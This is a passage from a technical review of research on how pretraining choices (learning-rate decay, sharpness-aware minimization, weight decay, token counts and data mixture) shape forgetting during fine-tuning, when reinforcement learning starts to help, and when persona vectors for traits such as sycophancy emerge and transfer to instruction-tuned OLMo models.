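| 8B | 500 billion | 225 billion | 0.102 | 62.4 / 64.5 | 44.7 / 43.7 |
| 1B | 2 trillion | 500 billion | 0.055 | 43.7 / 44.0 | 34.2 / 32.8 |

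The sets of tests differ between stages, so the figures before and after fine-tuning aren't comparable. The 8B token counts are also uncertain, because the batch size and number of steps in the paper imply about twice as many tokens.

The model with no decay had a worse base loss in all six comparisons but a better average after fine-tuning. The consistency is encouraging, but most of the gains are about a point or less and the tables have no error bars, so a difference of 0.3 points could easily be noise.

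After midtraining, the 8B model with no decay had a higher average score than the best decayed model because it did much better on GSM8K (54.7 against 47.3) and on DROP, a reading-comprehension test (36.4 against 29.9). But it did worse on AlpacaEval (64.1 against 69.7) and MMLU (42.9 against 49.5). Someone who wanted an assistant mainly to follow instructions might prefer the decayed model.

### Making the model flatter in other ways

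Watts and colleagues tried to reduce sharpness directly, using models of 20 to 150 million parameters and up to 192 billion tokens. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for weights whose loss stays low even after a small change in an unfavourable direction. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. The extra gradient roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

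Watts and colleagues fine-tuned each base model at many learning rates and plotted each resulting model's loss on the new task against its loss on pretraining text, so that they could compare forgetting between models that had learned the new task equally well. For a 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on StarCoder raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 with AdamW and by 0.1 with SAM, which is 80% less forgetting.

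SAM's advantage over AdamW grew with the token budget. AdamW models became increasingly fragile, as Springer and colleagues had found, while SAM models continued to improve up to the longest run. SAM models also forgot less than AdamW models with the same base loss, so using SAM wasn't just equivalent to a shorter run. How quickly a model becomes fragile with more tokens therefore depends on how it is trained.

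Raising the peak learning rate had a similar effect. With AdamW, higher peaks gave a better tradeoff between learning and forgetting, even when they made the base model worse. Damage from 4-bit quantization kept falling as the peak rose to the highest value tested, which was ten times the best rate for the base model.

Watts and colleagues also checked whether curvature could explain these improvements. Both SAM and higher peak rates reduced the curvature in the direction that fine-tuning moved the weights. But the curvature formula usually overestimated the damage from fine-tuning, and its error grew with more pretraining or a higher fine-tuning rate. Curvature is therefore useful for predicting which models will forget more, but it doesn't reliably predict how much they will forget.

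Applying SAM only during the final decay preserved much of its benefit while increasing compute by about 10% instead of 100%. To test this on a larger model, Watts and colleagues took OLMo 2 1B after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and midtrained it on another 50 billion, with and without SAM. Before fine-tuning, the SAM version averaged 42.9 on their benchmarks and the standard version 43.2. The SAM version then lost less performance than the standard one when fine-tuned: 31% less on the mathematics dataset MetaMath, 22% less on StackMathQA, also a mathematics dataset, and 35% less on Tülu 3. It also lost 40% less after 4-bit quantization.

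Their paper is inconsistent about a fourth dataset, MusicPile. The results section reports an improvement on all four datasets, but the conclusion says that SAM didn't reduce forgetting on MusicPile.

Weight decay, which is separate from learning-rate decay despite the name, also affects fine-tuning. At each step, the optimizer shrinks every weight by a small fraction equal to the learning rate times a constant λ, which developers usually set to 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) tried a range of λ values in models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on twelve tasks.

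At 20 tokens per parameter, λ = 1.0 gave the best average on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. For a 1B OLMo 2 model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the default λ of 0.1 gave the lowest base loss, 2.609. Raising λ to 0.3 increased the loss to 2.621 but gave the best results after fine-tuning.

Han and colleagues measured how well the models learned new tasks, not how much they forgot. They suggest explanations other than sharpness, including less overfitting to the pretraining data and representations that make categories easier for a simple classifier to separate. They also caution that the best weight decay value may be lower for longer training. Their longest run had less than a twentieth of OLMo-1B's final tokens per parameter, so it can't show whether stronger weight decay would prevent a reversal like the one in OLMo-1B.

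### A result in the other direction

Marin, an open project to build language models, found in *Experiment 950* that a schedule with higher learning rates made fine-tuning harder. Its 8B model had reasonable benchmark scores but followed instructions very badly after fine-tuning. The researchers suspected the model's warmup-stable-decay schedule, which keeps the learning rate high for longer than a cosine schedule does.

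Three models with 1.4 billion parameters were each trained on 1 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned with the same Tülu recipe. Their final pretraining losses were very similar. The table gives the average AlpacaEval score over four fine-tuning runs.

| Pretraining schedule | Peak learning rate | AlpacaEval average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmup-stable-decay | 10⁻³ | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Cosine | 10⁻³ | 0.88 | 0.27 |
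| Cosine | 3×10⁻⁴ | 1.10 | 0.21 |

The write-up calls the first schedule "linear" in one place and "WSD" in another, so its exact shape is unclear. All the scores are very low, which makes them a poor measure of useful instruction following. Still, the gap between the first and last models is more than three times its standard error, so variation between fine-tuning runs probably doesn't explain it. Other differences might explain it, since each schedule had only one pretraining run.

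According to Marin, keeping the learning rate high for longer produces larger weights. An update of a given size then changes them proportionally less, so a recipe designed for a model with smaller weights may not change the larger ones enough. Raising the fine-tuning learning rate fixed many of the 8B model's problems, although the team also corrected some errors in its chat formatting.

This fits Yano and colleagues' results better than it first appears to. In their experiments without midtraining, models pretrained at a constant learning rate usually did best with a higher fine-tuning rate than models pretrained with decay. For the 1B models pretrained on 350 billion tokens, the best fine-tuning rate was 3×10⁻⁴ without decay and 10⁻⁴ with it. A model that is less sensitive to weight changes is harder to damage, but it also needs larger changes to learn. Fine-tuning both kinds of model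 at the same low rate can therefore make the less sensitive one look like the worse starting point.

This may also explain why researchers disagree about which models are more adaptable. Rofin and colleagues describe sharp models as more prone to learn new features and forget old ones, while Yano and colleagues say that flat models adapt better. Both could be true if the first claim refers to a fixed fine-tuning learning rate and the second to the best rate for each model. This is also an inference, as neither group tested the other's claim.

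### Is a worse base model worth it?

Leaving out the learning rate decay isn't worthwhile for someone who plans to use the base model without further training. In the 8B model without midtraining, it raised the loss by 0.127, which makes perplexity about 14% higher, and improved the average score after fine-tuning by only about 1 point. Whether that small gain justifies a substantially worse base model depends on which abilities matter.

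Using SAM in midtraining looks like a better trade-off, because OLMo 2 1B lost only 0.3 points before fine-tuning and then forgot noticeably less on at least three datasets. Alternatively, developers using warmup-stable-decay could, with little extra effort, release the checkpoint from just before the cooldown alongside the finished model. People could then fine-tune the earlier checkpoint or use the finished model as it is. Yano and colleagues recommend releasing models trained without decay for this reason.

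All these results concern supervised fine-tuning, quantization or random noise. Watts and colleagues leave open whether sharpness has the same effect on preference tuning and RL.

### Do low fine-tuning rates remove the problem?

Low learning rates during fine-tuning reduce forgetting but don't eliminate it. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four 1B models (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on Anthropic-HH at several learning rates and compared them at the same training loss, so the low-rate versions had fit the data as well as the others. Lower rates preserved more of the models' general abilities and caused less representation drift, but every model still lost some ability.

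However, matching the training loss doesn't ensure that two models are equally good assistants. Rofin and colleagues advise using the lowest learning rate that doesn't harm performance on the target task, but they don't use their results to recommend a balance between forgetting and performance on new instructions. Lower rates usually need more steps to reach the same loss, so they also take more compute.

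Lowering the fine-tuning rate can limit the damage to a fragile model, but it can't always make up for how the model was pretrained. Springer and colleagues chose the rate separately for each OLMo-1B checkpoint and still found a reversal, although they chose it by the target score alone. Watts and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They tried fine-tuning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² on each small model and compared the best results at the same level of learning. The AdamW models still forgot more than the SAM models, and AdamW's best tradeoff between learning and forgetting often got worse with the longest pretraining.

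## How early in pretraining can reinforcement learning work?

RL can improve a 1-billion-parameter model after as few as 4 billion tokens of pretraining, at least when the pretraining data is rich in mathematics and the task is school mathematics. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) found this in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* by pretraining such a model and running RL on its checkpoints. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, mostly on web text, OLMo 2 7B gained almost nothing from RL on similar problems. When RL starts to work therefore seems to depend on the pretraining data and the task as well as the number of tokens.

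### Learning from checked answers

SFT needs a worked solution for every problem, while RL with a verifiable reward needs only the final answer. But RL can't work unless the model solves some problems by itself, and an early checkpoint may almost never do so.

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which works like this:

1. Sample a group of G responses to the same problem.
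2. Give each response a reward, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.
3. Compute each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Adjust the weights to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and responses with a negative advantage less probable.

Clipping limits how much a single update can change these probabilities. Many versions also penalize moving away from the model that RL started with.

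If only one response in a group of 32 is correct, its advantage is about 5.6, and each of the other 31 has an advantage of about −0.18. If all 32 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

If the model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, a group of G responses contains at least one success with probability

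1 − (1 − p)^G.

With 32 responses, this is 48% when p is 2%, but only 3% when p is 0.1%.

### Pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k responses to a problem is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. To estimate pass@k for one problem, researchers sample n responses, count the c correct ones and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If one response out of four is correct, pass@1 is 25%. There are six ways to choose two of the four responses, and three of them miss the correct one, so pass@2 is 50%.

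Two models can have the same pass@1 but very different pass@8, as in this invented test with two problems:

| Model | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 50% | 10% | 30% | 78% |
| After RL, first outcome | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |
| After RL, second outcome | 70% | 20% | 45% | 92% |

In the first outcome, which researchers call sharpening, the model becomes more reliable on a problem it could already solve and stops solving the other one. In the second, which Bansal and colleagues call expansion, it improves on both. Researchers have long disagreed about which outcome RL usually produces.

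### RL on the checkpoints of a 1B model

Bansal and colleagues pretrained a 1B model with OLMo 2's architecture on 50 billion tokens, or 50 per parameter, using a cosine schedule. They then applied three main recipes to its checkpoints:

- direct RL, with no SFT first;
- SFT on one worked solution per problem;
- the same SFT followed by RL on the same problems.

The problems came from OpenMathInstruct, a dataset with many worked solutions to each problem. The easier experiments used about 80,000 problems modelled on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. RL sampled 32 responses to each problem and gave an extra reward of 0.1 for the right answer format. Every recipe ran until its scores stopped improving, so the early checkpoints didn't do worse just because training ended too soon.

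At the 4-billion-token checkpoint, direct RL, which shows the model no worked solutions after pretraining, raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. Pass@8 and pass@32 also rose considerably. By 10 billion tokens, direct RL gave a higher pass@1 than SFT and about the same as SFT followed by RL. All three recipes were about equal on pass@8 and pass@32.

The model scored 2% before RL with eight worked examples in the prompt, but it answered without examples after RL. Even so, some of the gain may come from learning the answer format.

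The 18% figure is also favourable because the main results include only the runs that worked. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, RL failed with some random seeds, but Bansal and colleagues don't report how often. They do show one failed run at 4 billion tokens, in which pass@1 barely rose and pass@32 fell. Its reward on new problems stayed at about 0.1, which is what a model earns for correct formatting alone. Its reward on the training problems looked almost the same as in a successful run, so the training curve alone would not have revealed the failure. These failures had disappeared by 10 billion tokens.

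So, in this model and on this task, RL can work after 4 billion pretraining tokens and works reliably from about 10 billion. Both are below the compute-optimal budget for a model of this size, which is about 20 billion tokens.

### More solutions and harder problems

The ranking of the recipes changes when SFT gets more data. Bansal and colleagues repeated SFT with all the correct solutions in OpenMathInstruct, which average about 23 per problem. SFT alone then beat direct RL on pass@8 and pass@32, and SFT followed by RL had the best pass@1. Direct RL is therefore most attractive when worked solutions are scarce, and the case for skipping SFT is much weaker when a stronger model can easily write many of them.

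Direct RL also did less well on MATH, a set of competition problems. It improved the 1B model even at early checkpoints, but scored lower than SFT followed by RL throughout pretraining. Bansal and colleagues tried two ways to close the gap, and each required pretraining another model from scratch.

| Model | Pretraining data | Result of direct RL on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 50 billion tokens | Improves the model, but stays behind SFT followed by RL |
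| 4B | The same 50 billion tokens | Higher scores, but no larger gain over the base model |
| 1B | 60 billion tokens, including 10 billion more that are heavy in mathematics | Much larger gain; matches SFT and comes closer to SFT followed by RL |

The bigger model had a better score than the smaller one both before and after RL, but it gained no more from RL. The extra mathematics did increase the gain from RL.

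However, the extra data resembled the test problems. Before RL began, the 1B model's pretraining data already included about 1.1 billion tokens of solutions to MATH-style problems, some written as conversations and some as programs. The comparison supports including relevant data in pretraining, but it doesn't show that general mathematical text would have helped as much. It also uses only one pretraining run of each kind.

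### Side effects of RL and SFT

SFT lowered the average score on six general benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points, whether it used one solution per problem or all of them. Direct RL barely changed the scores.

Part of this difference may come from the training settings. The SFT learning rate was 4×10⁻⁵, 40 times the RL rate of 10⁻⁶, and higher fine-tuning rates generally cause more forgetting. The RL recipe also penalized moving away from the starting model. Comparing the two methods across several learning rates would show how much of the advantage comes from RL itself.

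The recipes also had different effects on pass@32. In the standard sequence, SFT raised it substantially, and RL then raised pass@1 while slightly lowering pass@32. Direct RL on the same checkpoint raised both. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model has already seen solutions to these problems during SFT, so RL only refines what it learned. Without SFT, the model has to find its own solutions, and it learns to solve more problems by doing so.

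But direct RL and SFT followed by RL ended at about the same pass@32. Direct RL started from a much lower score, so it had more room to improve. The results don't show that SFT left the model able to solve fewer problems. A higher pass@32 also doesn't prove that the base model could never have solved the new problems, since it might have solved them with hundreds of attempts.

Bansal and colleagues combined the two methods by computing one update from RL and one from SFT at each step, then applying the average. At every checkpoint they tested, this gave the best pass@32 of any recipe with one solution per problem, and it preserved the general scores about as well as direct RL did. Pass@1 was lower than with direct RL or SFT alone, so the method suits someone who can sample several answers and check them.

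### How much does the pretraining mixture matter?

The pretraining data makes the result at 4 billion tokens less surprising. The data came from DOLMino, a high-quality collection that Ai2 used for OLMo 2's midtraining. Mathematics made up 20% of it, so the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens had already been trained on roughly 800 million tokens of mathematics. The mixture also contained FLAN, a large set of tasks written as instructions with answers, so the model had already been trained on something similar to SFT data. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their data has a higher share of mathematics than typical web-scale collections.

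OLMo 2 7B is a useful contrast because most of its pretraining used a broad mixture dominated by web text, and specialised data came only in midtraining. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran RL for 500 steps on the model's public checkpoints, with several random seeds for each. They trained on newly generated arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K.

At 34 billion tokens, RL that rewarded correct answers raised accuracy by an average of 0.4 points. That checkpoint had been trained on about 5 tokens per parameter, close to the 4 per parameter at which RL first worked in the 1B model. At 3.9 trillion tokens, the end of ordinary pretraining, accuracy before RL was 2.5%, and the same RL raised it by an average of 79.5 points. The near-zero base score was almost no help in predicting this gain. As with the tasks that improve only after SFT, pretraining had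 prepared the model to learn something it couldn't yet do.

The mixture is probably a large part of why RL worked so much earlier in the 1B model, but the length of RL training and the tests also differed. At the settings they list, Bansal and colleagues trained on about 1,600 batches of problems, roughly three times the 500 steps used for OLMo 2 7B. To isolate the mixture's effect, someone would have to pretrain two otherwise identical models, one on web text and one on DOLMino, and run the same RL on both.

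A model can also be ready for RL on one task long before it is ready for another. The best RL run from OLMo 2 7B's 462-billion-token checkpoint reached 97.5% on questions that involved looking up invented facts, where guessing gives 25%. On the arithmetic problems, the best run from the same checkpoint reached only 8.5%.

### Gains from random rewards

Mao and colleagues also ran RL with rewards decided by a coin toss, regardless of whether the answer was correct. At the end of ordinary pretraining, this raised accuracy by an average of only 4.3 points. After another 5 billion tokens of midtraining, the average gain was 26.8 points from a starting accuracy of 13.5%, and four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%.

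A random reward can't teach the model which answers are right, but it can still change how the model answers. Mao and colleagues suggest that random updates sometimes strengthen useful behaviour that the prompt already brings out. They also allow for a shallower explanation, in which the model just becomes more consistent at producing answers it could already find. The effect was unstable across twelve midtraining checkpoints. The average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints.

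This is a reason for caution about the 1B model, which was trained on the kind of data that OLMo 2 7B saw only in midtraining. Some of its gain from RL may have come from using existing skills more consistently and depended little on the reward. Bansal and colleagues report no runs with random rewards, so their results can't show how much of the gain depended on the reward. At 4 billion tokens, though, the 1B model was very weak, and random rewards had large effects on OLMo 2 7B only after far more pretraining.

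The order was similar in Olmo 3 7B, where rewards for correct answers began to help before random rewards did. In SmolLM2-1.7B, a smaller open model from Hugging Face, correct rewards helped substantially at the later checkpoints tested, while random rewards stayed weak. Ai2 has also run RL directly on the finished Olmo 3 base model, after removing problems that overlapped with the pretraining and midtraining data so that leaked answers couldn't explain the gains (*Olmo 3*, 2025). That is a good safeguard, but runs on a finished model can't show when in pretraining RL first became effective.

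### RL after pretraining on chess

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of chess models, reaches a less optimistic conclusion about starting RL early. The researchers chose chess because a program can check every move and small models can play reasonably well, which made it practical to run many combinations of pretraining and RL.

Models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters were pretrained on human chess games from the website Lichess, written as sequences of moves. Post-training used puzzles in which each position has one best move. SFT first taught each model to write out several possible continuations before choosing its answer. GRPO then gave a reward of 1 only if the model found every move in the solution. The main analysis covers 36 runs with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters.

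RL did little to improve weakly pretrained checkpoints. With a small total compute budget, pretraining for longer worked better than starting RL sooner. The best share of compute for RL grew with the budget, rising from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

Shen and colleagues summarized the results in a formula. Let N be the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, L the pretraining loss on games the model hadn't seen, and C the amount of computation spent on RL. The predicted pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty is

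R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20).

The first term is the predicted score when C is 10²⁰ operations. It rises as the pretraining loss falls:

f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85L).

The second factor, g, is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It grows with the logarithms of both N and T.

| Pretraining loss | Predicted pass@1 at 10²⁰ operations of RL |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 14% |
| 0.50 | 24% |
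| 0.45 | 43% |

Small improvements in pretraining loss therefore make a large difference to the score after RL. The effect on how fast the score rises with RL compute is smaller. Pretraining on ten times as many tokens adds about 1.7 points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, leaving aside its effect on the loss.

To check the formula, Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time and predicted its results from the others. The typical error was about 1 point when they used the measured pretraining loss, and 2 points when they also had to predict the loss. The error rose to 4.8 points when they left out all the 680-million-parameter runs, so predictions for larger models are less reliable. The formula also can't hold for unlimited RL compute, because its predicted score grows without limit. Shen and colleagues present it as a description of the range they measured.

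In chess, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiments with SFT, RL mostly improved pass@1. Pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models and sometimes fell. An analysis of one 50-million-parameter model suggests why. On easy puzzles, RL mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. So neither "sharpening" nor "expansion" fully describes what RL did, even within a single run.

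### Can both studies be right?

The chess results conflict with the early success on GSM8K less than they appear to. Bansal and colleagues asked whether RL improves an early checkpoint, while Shen and colleagues also asked whether starting early is a good use of compute. RL can raise a score from 2% to 18% and still be a poor use of compute if more pretraining would have led to a much higher score. Every chess run also included SFT before RL, so the chess results provide no evidence about direct RL.

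Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment on mathematics with a 1B model of the OLMo 2 design, pretrained on up to 200 billion tokens. About 70% of the data was mathematical web text. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens and gave each the same 5-billion-token cooldown, followed by SFT and RL. Checkpoints with more pretraining finished with higher scores and improved faster during RL. A difference in learning-rate decay can't explain this result, because every checkpoint had the same cooldown.

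The longest run used about 135 tokens per parameter, far below the ratio at which OLMo-1B became worse after SFT, so it can't show whether a similar reversal happens with RL. OLMo 2 7B still improved a lot with RL at about 560 tokens per parameter, which is some evidence against a reversal up to that point.

The relation between pretraining loss and RL performance may also be unusually strong in these experiments. The chess models were pretrained only on chess, so a lower loss meant better prediction of chess moves. The mathematics model was pretrained mostly on mathematics. An ordinary language model's loss is an average over recipes, news, code and other text, so it could fall without much improvement in arithmetic. This would fit Bansal and colleagues' finding that mathematical data increased the gain from RL more than model size did.

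As with SFT, the gain from RL eventually shrinks as the base model improves. In a controlled experiment with problems of adjustable length, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that RL helped most when hard problems made up a limited part of pretraining, raising pass@128 on the longest problems by more than 22 points. When pretraining covered more of the intermediate problems, both the base model and the final model improved, but RL added less. *EvoLM* (2025), using models of up to 4 billion parameters, also found diminishing returns from very long training. The likely pattern is that RL adds little at first, then a great deal, then less again, while the score after RL keeps rising.

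### Predicting whether RL will work

Running RL on many checkpoints takes a lot of compute, so a lighter test of whether a checkpoint is ready for RL would be useful. Bansal and colleagues found that base checkpoints with a higher pass@k also had a higher pass@k after RL, on both GSM8K and MATH. They suggest measuring a base checkpoint's pass@k before committing to a full run.

There is good reason to expect pass@k to predict how much a checkpoint will gain from RL. When RL samples 32 responses per problem, pass@32 on the training problems is roughly the proportion of problems with at least one correct response, which gives the model something to learn from. But Bansal and colleagues measured pass@k on the test problems and plotted it against the final score. A checkpoint that starts higher would often finish higher even if RL added the same amount to every checkpoint, so their result is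 better evidence about the final score than about the gain.

Pass@1 alone can be a poor predictor of how well a checkpoint will score after RL. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo 2 7B checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on the arithmetic problems before RL. After the same RL with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. The starting scores came from one answer per problem, so pass@32 might have shown a difference between the two checkpoints.

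*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) makes the same idea more precise for small agents that must learn to switch to a new action. The outcome depended on how many groups of attempts were likely to contain a success with the new action. RL strengthened the old habit when this number was below a threshold, but above it the agents discovered the new action and used it more widely. The fitted threshold didn't hold for other model sizes or lower learning rates. The same measure gave the expected results on single decisions by four public checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, but the model couldn't yet play whole games reliably enough for an RL experiment.

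Bansal and colleagues tested whether sampling more responses per problem helps when successes are rare. They compared 5 and 64 responses, using hard problems to imitate early checkpoints and easy problems to imitate late ones. Both settings eventually reached similar scores, and 5 responses usually needed less compute. They didn't test real early checkpoints, so more samples might still help a model that solves almost nothing.

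Results from an earlier RL run may predict what RL will improve better than any test of the base model. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found that separate RL runs from the same base model tend to fix the same problems, and that the problems RL can fix differ between base models. The results of one existing checkpoint predicted these improvements better than any combination of signals available in advance. For a new pretraining run, that would mean running at least one RL experiment before forecasting the results of others.

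## When do the internal features that alignment training uses appear?

Internal directions that track traits such as malice and sycophancy appear early in pretraining. In OLMo 3 7B, researchers could extract them after about 13 billion tokens (roughly 2 per parameter). For comparison, RL on arithmetic barely improved an OLMo 2 7B checkpoint pretrained on 34 billion tokens. But the early directions have little effect on the finished assistant, and their existence doesn't show that alignment training would work on such an early checkpoint.

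### What a persona vector is

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. The list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A persona vector is a direction in that space that tracks a character trait, so activations lie further along it when the model's writing shows that trait. Researchers can strengthen the trait by adding the vector to the activations while the model writes, a technique called steering.

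Chen and colleagues developed persona vectors in 2025 for instruction-tuned models. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted the method to base models. They described a character called Alex and gave the model the start of a sentence about him, such as one in which he finds a neighbour's lost wallet. For each trait, they did the following:

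1. Generate continuations from 100 prompts in which the description gives Alex the trait, and from matching prompts that give him the opposite trait.
2. Have a judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, score the continuations, and keep only coherent ones that express the intended character.
3. Average the activations at one layer over the tokens of each continuation.
4. Subtract the mean for the opposite trait from the mean for the trait.

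The invented example below has two dimensions and three continuations of each sort.

| | Alex has the trait | Alex has the opposite trait |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation 1 | (3, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Continuation 2 | (5, 3) | (2, −3) |
| Continuation 3 | (4, 2) | (1, −2) |
| Mean | (4, 2) | (1, −2) |

The difference between the means is v = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the direction with length 1 is (0.6, 0.8). Steering replaces each activation h with

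h + c · μ · v/‖v‖,

where μ is the typical length of an activation in the steered model and c sets the strength. If μ is 4 and c is 0.5, steering adds (1.2, 1.6). An activation of (2, 1) becomes (3.2, 2.6), and its position along the direction moves from 2 to 4.

For most traits in OLMo 3 7B, c was 0.5, so steering added a vector half as long as a typical activation. Such a large change might disrupt the model whatever its direction, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested random vectors of the same length, and vectors computed after shuffling the trait labels. Neither raised the trait scores much, and the real vectors had effects 3 to 10 times larger.

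### When the directions become usable

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens, and used each vector to steer the checkpoint it came from. The table gives the resulting increase in the judge's trait score, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Trait | First checkpoint with a statistically significant effect | Increase there | Increase at the final base model |
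|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 12.6 billion tokens | 9.7 | 16.5 |
| Sycophantic | 12.6 billion tokens | 12.1 | 16.2 |
| Impolite | 12.6 billion tokens | 16.9 | 38.1 |
| Humorous | 29.4 billion tokens | 2.0 | 5.3 |

The two earlier checkpoints, at 4.2 and 8.4 billion tokens, produced no usable vectors because their text was incoherent or didn't express the trait. The method can only find a trait once the model can write about it, so the features may appear before the method can detect them.

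The effects also vary a lot between neighbouring checkpoints. Steering towards sycophancy had no significant effect at four of the first seven checkpoints where extraction worked. It then raised the sycophancy score by 42.5 points at 415 billion tokens, but by only 16.2 at the final checkpoint. Each test used only 20 prompts, with 10 continuations each. Steering towards impoliteness gave the clearest early result, with a significant effect at every checkpoint from 12.6 billion tokens onwards.

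The directions kept changing after they became usable. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared each vector with the one from the final base model by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The earliest vectors had a similarity of about 0.3. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions would almost always have a similarity close to zero, so the early vectors clearly resemble the final ones, but most of the final direction formed later. Similarity rose steadily with more pretraining, and the largest changes between neighbouring checkpoints came early.

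A trait also has more than one direction. For evil, Moskvoretskii and colleagues also brought out the trait with dialogues and with short stories. The resulting vectors had similarities below 0.5 with each other and with the original, yet each one raised evil scores overall. Some of the change during pretraining may therefore reflect which version of a trait a checkpoint tends to write. For instance, the evil continuations became more sadistic early in pretraining.

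Apertus-8B gave broadly similar results, but its first public checkpoint is at 210 billion tokens, or 26 per parameter, so these results can't confirm the timing found in OLMo 3. The evil and impolite vectors already worked at that checkpoint. The sycophancy vector first had a significant effect at 630 billion tokens.

*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) tested checkpoints from two 7B models, Amber and Crystal, and also found that models become steerable for different concepts at different times. Steering had its clearest effect at a strength of about 10 in Crystal and about 3 in Amber. A test at one fixed strength could therefore miss a usable direction, so it is uncertain exactly when each concept becomes steerable.

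### Do early directions still steer the finished assistant?

Ai2 turned the OLMo 3 base model into its Instruct model with SFT, then DPO, then RL. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered the Instruct model with vectors extracted from the base checkpoints. The last column gives the effect of a vector extracted from the Instruct model itself.

| Trait | Vector from 12.6 billion tokens | From 415 billion | From 2.97 trillion | From the final base model | From the Instruct model |
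|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.1 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 11.3 | 19.4 |
| Sycophantic | 4.7 | 7.2 | 11.1 | 7.1 | 20.1 |
| Impolite | 0.8 (not significant) | 1.2 (not significant) | 6.3 | 9.6 | 20.6 |
| Humorous | No vector | 0.2 (not significant) | 1.3 | 1.2 | 8.6 |

The paper's abstract describes the vectors as forming within 0.22% of pretraining and remaining effective in post-trained models. Only the sycophancy result supports this for the earliest vectors. The earliest evil vector had a statistically significant effect on the Instruct model, but of only a tenth of a point out of 100. Impolite vectors had no significant effect until 2.97 trillion tokens, about halfway through pretraining. Vectors from the final base model have substantial effects on three of the four traits, so post-training keeps much of what the model learned in pretraining.

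The evil vector from 12.6 billion tokens raised the score by 9.7 points in its own checkpoint, so the weak early results don't mean that early checkpoints represent the traits poorly. Later pretraining may have moved the same feature to a different direction, which the old vector no longer matched.

In Apertus, the transfer depended even more on the trait. The final base model's vectors raised the Instruct model's sycophancy score by 29.8 points and its impoliteness score by 28.7, but its evil score by only 4.5.

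The results also suggest that DPO reduces harmful traits more than RL does. In OLMo 3, DPO roughly halved the effect of the final base model's evil and impolite vectors, while RL changed it little. The evil vector raised the score by 24.0 points after SFT, 12.6 after DPO and 11.3 after RL. For the impolite vector, the increases were 20.0, 10.3 and 9.6 points.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining forms personas and post-training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses them. This supports a hypothesis from Anthropic researchers that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and post-training selects one. The evidence fits that view, but it doesn't show that DPO works by changing these directions. DPO could instead teach the model a separate habit of refusing, which would make the directions less effective without changing them.

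### How the whole space of activations changes

Li and colleagues studied how a model's activations spread out overall, without looking for any particular trait. They took the final-layer activations at the last token of 15,000 web texts and calculated how much the activations vary along each of their main directions. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance along direction i, their first measure is

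RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

which is roughly the number of directions the model is using. If four directions each have a quarter of the variance, RankMe is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, it is about 2.6.

The second measure, α-ReQ, describes how quickly the variance falls from the direction with the most variance to the direction with the least. It is the exponent α of a curve proportional to i^(−α), fitted to the variance along each direction i. With α = 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with α = 2 it has a hundredth. A higher α means the variance is concentrated in fewer directions.

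Training loss falls steadily in OLMo 2 and Pythia, but these measures rise and fall. Li and colleagues divide pretraining into three phases.

| Phase | Change in geometry | What happens to the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Warmup | RankMe falls sharply | Output is repetitive and pays little attention to context |
| Expansion, which they call "entropy-seeking" | RankMe grows two to three times; α falls | Predictions increasingly match how often short phrases occur in the pretraining data |
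| Compression, which they call "compression-seeking" | RankMe falls; α rises | Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, happens here |

The three-phase sequence appeared in OLMo 2 at 1 and 7 billion parameters and in Pythia from 160 million to 12 billion. OLMo 2 7B went through further expansion and compression later in pretraining, so three phases may not describe the whole run.

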